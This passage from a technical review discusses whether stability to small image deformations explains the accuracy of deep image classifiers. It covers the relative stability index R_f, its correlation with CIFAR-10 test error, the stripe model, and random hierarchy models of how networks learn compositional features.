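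Sevetlidis applied this construction to a CIFAR-10 classifier by appending features that encode how an image had been transformed. A simple classifier could then identify the transformation from the representation with 79% accuracy, up from 59%. All the reported distances between the representations of images and their transformed copies also grew, but no image's predicted label changed.

The ambiguity disappears if the final layer gives different outputs for any two different representations that occur, because an invariant prediction then requires an invariant representation. But a layer that turns 2,048 features into 1,000 class scores can give the same scores for different representations, and ordinary training can leave information in the representation that the final layer doesn't use. Sevetlidis trained bird classifiers in five ways and selected models with similar accuracy (87.7%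 to 89.0%). The average distance between the representations of an image and its transformed copy ranged from 0.28 to 0.44, although runs of the same method also varied by about 0.1. Measuring stability at the output avoids the ambiguity, because two networks that make identical predictions get the same stability score.

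## Whether stability explains accuracy

Bruna and Mallat proposed that deep networks classify images well because training makes them stable to small deformations. If that is right, more accurate networks should be more stable. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) tested this on a range of architectures in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. On CIFAR-10, stability to deformations alone predicted accuracy only moderately well, but stability to deformations relative to stability to random noise predicted it almost perfectly.

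Earlier experiments had not settled whether stability explains accuracy. Azulay and Weiss shifted images, as did Zhang, but Petrini and colleagues object that those tests either cropped the image or made it look very different from the training images. Ruderman and colleagues warped images but did not study how stability affects accuracy.

### Drawing typical deformations

A test of typical stability needs random warps that nobody has chosen to be harmful. Petrini and colleagues draw theirs from the maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one with a given average squared gradient. The horizontal displacement at position (u, v), with both coordinates running from 0 to 1, is then a sum of waves that vanish at the edges of the image:

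τ_u = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv).

The vertical displacement has the same form with its own coefficients. Each C_ij is a Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²), so on average all the waves contribute equally to the squared gradient. The "temperature" T sets the size of the warp. The cutoff c excludes fine ripples by limiting the sum to waves with i² + j² ≤ c².

For a 32 by 32 image and c = 3, only four waves in each direction qualify. A temperature T of about 0.0019 gives a root-mean-square displacement of one pixel and a root-mean-square gradient of about 0.19. By the paper's estimate, at least half of the warps are reversible if T is below about 0.013, so a one-pixel warp is well within the limit.

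The measurements use warps of about one pixel. With much smaller warps, the result depends on how the software fills in values between pixels.

### The relative stability index

Petrini and colleagues introduced the index R_f, which Tomasini and colleagues later used to study pooling. Its exact form is

R_f = typical ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / typical ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

Here f is the network's output, τx is the warped image, and η is noise in a random direction, with length equal to the average distance between an image and its warped copy. "Typical" means the median over test images and random warps or noise.

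The bend of the handwritten 1 shows how the index works. It changes 20 pixel values by 1 each, which gives the change a squared length of 20, so the noise must have the same squared length. The table compares three simple functions of the 16 by 16 image, using their response to this one bend of this one image and their mean response to noise.

| Function | Squared change, bend | Squared change, noise | Ratio |
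|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every pixel | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Add up each column | 116 | 20 | 5.8 |
| Add up the whole image | 0 | 20 | 0 |

Copying the pixels gives a ratio of 1 by construction. Column sums give a higher ratio because the bend moves several pixels out of one column and into another, and these changes add up. The bend does not change the total brightness.

The index R_f also equals D_f/G_f, where D_f is the response to deformations and G_f is the response to noise, both scaled like D and G in the analysis of pooling. Suppose two networks both have D_f = 0.02, but G_f is 0.5 in one and 0.05 in the other. They are equally stable to deformations, yet R_f is 0.04 in the first and 0.4 in the second.

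### Before and after training

Before training, R_f was close to 1 at every depth in the stronger architectures. After training, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1 for ResNets and EfficientNets on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Relative stability before training therefore does not identify a good architecture.

R_f did not fall this way in simpler networks. In a fully connected network with four hidden layers, R_f started near 1 and rose during training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, R_f fell to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested. Petrini argues in the 2023 thesis that a fully connected network can overfit when it learns features for image tasks, so a kernel method with fixed features may do better.

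ResNet18 reached similar values of R_f without the random shifts and flips used in standard training, so this augmentation probably doesn't explain the networks' stability to deformations. Training on randomly warped images lowered R_f further, but only slightly.

Networks also need data to become relatively stable. On CIFAR-10, they needed about 1,000 training images to do so, and R_f then kept falling as the training set grew. The argument that stability reduces the number of examples needed assumes that the learner has a stable representation from the start, whereas these networks have to learn stability from the same labelled images they use to learn the classes. They may still benefit from it later in training, but they cannot get the full saving of a network with stability built in.

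### The correlation with test error

Petrini and colleagues trained 15 architectures on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with five runs each. They ranged from fully connected networks to EfficientNets. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and the test error was 0.97, and the points lay close to the curve

test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f.

On the curve, the error is 2% at R_f = 0.01 and about 6% at R_f = 0.1. The error halves when R_f falls to a quarter of its value. The two networks with the same D_f in the earlier example would have errors of about 4% and 13%.

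Depth and skip connections (links that let a signal bypass some layers) predicted the error much less well. Training an EfficientNet on ImageNet before CIFAR-10 improved both its accuracy and its relative stability.

The correlations were weaker on most other datasets. A negative value for G_f means that networks with lower error were more sensitive to noise.

| Dataset | D_f | G_f | R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
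| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

The relative index predicts accuracy much better than D_f on CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, only slightly better on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet, and worse on SVHN. The correlation of 0.97 is therefore the strongest result and isn't typical. The Tiny ImageNet comparison leaves out the fully connected networks and LeNet because they could not learn the task. Part of the high correlation on CIFAR-10 may come from the wide gap between these primitive designs and modern ones.

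Much of the correlation also comes from the networks' response to noise. On CIFAR-10, G_f alone predicts the error better than D_f does. To check whether this was an artefact of training on clean images, Tomasini and colleagues added some noise to the training images, and the same pattern of correlations remained. They also note that R_f measured before training does not correlate with the eventual error, so it cannot be used to pick an architecture in advance.

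As the training set grew, D_f rose in some combinations of network and dataset and fell in others, while G_f always rose. These results only partly support Bruna and Mallat's hypothesis that training reduces the response to deformations. Accurate networks, however, all respond much less to deformations than to other changes of the same size.

### The stripe model

Petrini and colleagues explain the growing sensitivity to noise with the stripe model. Each input is a list of d Gaussian numbers, but the label depends on only one of them, x∥. As x∥ increases, the label alternates between +1 and −1, which divides the space into parallel stripes. The other d − 1 directions are irrelevant to the label, as deformations are to the label of an image.

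Suppose two training points lie on opposite sides of a boundary, 0.1 apart along x∥ and 5 apart in the irrelevant directions. A network that ignores the irrelevant directions has to change its output from −1 to +1 over a distance of 0.1, so its slope must be 20. Because its output is the same all along the boundary, the slope is equally steep everywhere on it, including in regions without training points. A network that is equally sensitive in all directions can fit both points with a slope of only 0.4, since they are about 5 apart overall. Fitting them therefore does little to produce a sharp boundary between the stripes.

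On this interpretation, ignoring irrelevant changes lets a network find the boundary from fewer examples, and the resulting steep slopes make it more sensitive to noise. Accurate networks would then have both a low R_f and a high G_f, as observed. Lowering R_f improves performance in the stripe model, according to work by Paccolat and colleagues that Petrini and colleagues cite. It is unclear whether image classifiers work the same way, because deformations are not fixed directions in the space of images.

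The model also predicts how relative stability grows with the number of training examples P. With few examples, chance patterns in the data give the irrelevant directions some weight. In a network with one hidden layer, this weight shrinks as 1/√P, so R_f, which uses squared changes, falls as 1/P. Simulations with d = 30 confirmed this. ResNets trained on images followed the same law over part of the range. EfficientNets did not clearly follow it, and their R_f fell less.

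### Testing the causal reading

A correlation across architectures does not show that stability produces accuracy. Part of the correlation is almost automatic, because accuracy on both original and warped images implies stable labels, whatever produced the accuracy. If a network labels 98% of the original images and 98% of their warped copies correctly, it must give both versions the same label at least 96% of the time. The link is looser for R_f, which compares the sizes of changes in the outputs.

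A better test is to change a network's stability and measure the effect on its error, and several experiments come close to this. When Zhu and colleagues penalised a network for changing its output with the viewpoint, accuracy first rose and then fell as the penalty grew. Zhang's blurring made networks more consistent under shifts and slightly more accurate. But selecting a standard crop made DINOv2 more stable and less accurate. These experiments concern viewpoint and shifts, and blurring also changes what information a network receives.

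*A Generalization Theory based on Independent and Task-Identically Distributed Assumption* (2019) reports an experiment that varied how invariant image classifiers were to factors unrelated to the task. Test error was lower when invariance was greater in all three convolutional designs examined. Varying invariance is closer to a causal test than comparing finished architectures is, but it can also change other things a network learns, so the result does not isolate the effect of invariance. When invariance was low, ResNet and DenseNet did better than VGG, which suggests that the design affects accuracy in other ways too.

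Petrini and colleagues lowered R_f by training networks on random warps. This could have directly tested whether stability to deformations explains accuracy, but they report only the change in R_f for these networks, not the change in test error.

Newer models show related correlations. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, examined 150 ImageNet models, including vision transformers, and 90 CIFAR-10 models. They rotated each image by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or removed its colour, and computed a score called effective invariance. If the predicted class changes, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the square root of the product of the model's confidences on the original and altered images, so confidences of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. Across the ImageNet models, accuracy had a correlation above 0.9 with rotation invariance on each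 test set shown, and above 0.8 with colour invariance.

This extends the link to other architectures and transformations but does not replicate the result for deformations. The score is also higher for more confident predictions, and confidence may correlate with accuracy. Deng and colleagues also measured invariance with Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, where a smaller distance means more invariance. Its correlation with accuracy was still strong on ordinary ImageNet images (−0.86) but ranged from −0.30 to 0.13 on the other three test sets compared.

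Models trained on more data tended to be both more invariant and more accurate, and adding data seemed to improve both more than augmentation did. Differences in training set size could therefore explain the correlation between invariance and accuracy, even if invariance does not itself improve accuracy.

### A hierarchy of features

Tomasini and colleagues suggested another common cause. A network can safely discard the exact position of a feature, such as an eye, only after it has detected the feature. Networks that detect features better may therefore be both more accurate and more stable. Tomasini and Wyart developed this idea using artificial data in which the features and the permitted movements are known.

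*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues, 2023) introduced the random hierarchy model. Each class can produce any of m groups of s high-level features. Each high-level feature can produce any of m groups of s lower-level features, and so on for L levels. Groups that come from the same feature are *synonyms*. The rules are random but fixed for the whole dataset, and no group can come from two features.

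The table gives a small example with two classes, two levels, two synonyms for each symbol and groups of two.

| Symbol | Its two synonyms |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | A B, or C A |
| Class 2 | B C, or C B |
| A | x y, or z z |
| B | y x, or x z |
| C | y y, or z x |

Class 1 can produce A B, which can produce x y x z. The learner sees only x y x z and its class. Replacing the first pair, x y, with its synonym z z gives z z x z, which is still in class 1. A learner that recognises both x y and z z as A has a shorter string to classify.

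The learner can use the labels to infer which pairs are synonyms. Strings that begin with x y or z z all belong to class 1, those that begin with y x or x z all belong to class 2, and those that begin with y y or z x are split evenly. Pairs with the same class frequencies are likely to be synonyms, so the learner can group them before it knows the rest of the rules.

With more levels, these frequencies become harder to tell apart. In a large random model with v features per level, the relative differences between the true class frequencies are about √(mv/m^L). With P training examples, random errors in the estimated frequencies are about √(n_c mv/P), where n_c is the number of classes. The differences become visible when the two are equal, which gives

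P = n_c m^L.

Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks need about this many examples to learn the task. For ten classes, m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3, that is 10,000 examples, out of 100 million possible inputs. The hidden layers become insensitive to exchanging synonyms at the same training-set size. Two-layer fully connected networks need a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs. So do deep networks trained so that their features stay nearly fixed, even if their architecture matches the hierarchy.

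They also removed the differences in class frequencies while keeping the hierarchy. Deep convolutional networks then performed close to chance in many cases, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. A hierarchy alone is therefore not enough to make learning easy, and the labels must also give some information about the low-level features.

As a rough check on real images, Cagnetta and colleagues assume L = 3 and m between 5 and 15 for CIFAR-10. The formula then gives about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak support, because nobody has measured L or m for photographs.

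### Adding room for features to move

In the random hierarchy model, every feature has a fixed place. Tomasini and Wyart add blank positions, reasoning that a few lines can define a drawing and that small changes in the distances between the lines don't change its meaning. In their sparse random hierarchy model, each feature can occupy any one of s₀ + 1 positions, and the other s₀ are blank. A blank produces only blanks at the next level.

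With s₀ = 1 and a dot for each blank, the pair x y can appear as x · y ·, x · · y, · x y · or · x · y. Moving only x changes the distance between them, much as a deformation does, but the label stays the same. The results were similar when features could move anywhere within their group as long as they kept their order.

The number of examples needed depends on the architecture. Up to constants, it is

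(s₀ + 1)^L n_c m^L for a locally connected network, and

(s₀ + 1)² n_c m^L for a convolutional network.

The constant for locally connected networks also appears to grow as s^(L/2). If s₀ is 2 in the earlier example of ten classes, m = 10 and L = 3, then, ignoring the constants, the locally connected network needs 27 × 10,000 = 270,000 examples and the convolutional network needs 9 × 10,000 = 90,000. Sharing weights therefore reduces the number of examples by a factor of three, or by a factor of 27 if L is 5.

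When features have fixed positions, the number of examples needed falls from 90,000 to 10,000. A network that already ignored the movements would presumably face only this easier task, so in this model built-in stability might reduce the number of examples the convolutional network needs by a factor of about nine. The networks here have to learn the stability, which takes extra examples.

Sparsity looks more favourable if the input size is fixed. The next table uses inputs with 4,096 positions, s = 2 and ten classes with m = 10. It includes the factor s^(L/2) for locally connected networks but omits the other constants.

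| Blanks per feature, s₀ | Levels, L | Informative positions | Locally connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4,096 | 6.4 × 10^14 | 10^13 |
| 1 | 6 | 64 | 5.1 × 10^9 | 4 × 10^7 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 1.0 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^6 |

The large reduction comes mainly from having fewer levels, because a sparse input of a given size contains fewer features to combine. The reduction therefore doesn't measure how much stability saves.

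### Why stability and accuracy appear together

Tomasini and Wyart measured how much a network's second layer changed when they exchanged synonyms and when they moved features. Both sensitivities and the test error dropped at about the same training-set size. This held for locally connected, convolutional and fully connected networks, and for common designs such as VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet.

A high-level feature can produce any of its synonyms in any of the permitted positions, and all these versions have the same relationship to the label. For example, if feature A produces x y and z z, each in four arrangements, all eight patterns carry the same information about the label. A network that groups patterns by their relationship to the label will therefore group all eight together and become insensitive to synonyms and movements at once.

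The same argument explains the factor for locally connected networks. Each first-layer weight takes input from one position, which contains a feature in only 1 of (s₀ + 1)^L inputs. For s₀ = 2 and L = 3, that is 1 in 27, so the network needs 27 times as many examples to detect the same pattern. Tomasini and Wyart show that, in a simplified setting, one step of gradient descent can then group the equivalent versions. Once the network has found the lowest-level features, the remaining task has one fewer level and is much easier.

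This account reproduces the correlation across architectures. When different networks train on the same number of examples, those that have learned more of the hierarchy are both more accurate and less sensitive to movement. Stability then indicates that a network has found the right features, and it need not itself improve accuracy to explain the correlation. The account also fits the finding that fully connected networks achieve neither low error nor relative stability on CIFAR-10.

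This account leaves part of the original finding unexplained. On the artificial data, Tomasini and Wyart measure only sensitivity to deformations, which corresponds to D_f. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between D_f and the error is only 0.62, and the much higher correlation for R_f depends on the growing sensitivity to noise. The way networks pool features may explain that growth, but the sparse hierarchy alone does not predict it.

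Tomasini and Wyart also say they do not know why the factor for convolutional networks is (s₀ + 1)². A more important limit is that they have no method for exchanging synonyms in photographs, so they could not test whether real networks learn both kinds of insensitivity together. They suggest using diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, to replace low-level features while keeping the rest of the image. Another option is to replace words with synonyms in text.

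### Later work on learned hierarchies

The formula n_c m^L rested on experiments and approximate arguments, but studies from 2026 have extended the hierarchy model and begun to supply proofs. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) addresses the conjecture that deep networks need on the order of m^L examples and shallow ones m^(s^L). For m = 10, s = 2 and L = 3, these are 1,000 and 100 million. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) proves that residual networks trained one layer at a time can learn a broad class of hierarchies, even when neither the architecture nor the training method uses any knowledge of the hierarchy.

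The number of examples needed to learn synonyms also depends on what the network has to predict. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares class labels with targets that need no labels. A network that fills in missing parts of the raw input needs on the order of v m^(L+1) examples to recover the hierarchy. One that predicts its own representation of nearby parts needs only about v m³, apart from logarithmic factors, however many levels there are. With v = m = 10 and L = 5, the first network needs about ten million examples and the second about 10,000, while learning from labels with ten classes takes about one million.

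This saves data because, once the network has learned one level of the hierarchy, it predicts features at that level from their neighbours, so the relationship it has to detect never becomes weaker. The data needed grew with m³, as predicted, for a clustering algorithm, a neural network and data2vec, an existing method that trains networks to predict their own representations. Predicting features in this way recovers every level except the class labels, which cannot be learned from unlabelled data. In this model, a network can therefore learn most of the invariance to synonyms without labels.

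In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) remove the fixed positions in a different way. Each feature can produce two or three lower-level features, so a string with three levels can have 8 to 27 symbols. An extra symbol near the beginning shifts everything after it, and the learner has to work out which symbols belong together. The same short string can also have more than one possible origin. Even so, an algorithm that uses correlations between the class and short runs of neighbouring symbols can learn the rules from a number of examples that grows only as a power of the typical string length. Convolutional networks and transformers needed the amounts of data that this analysis predicts.
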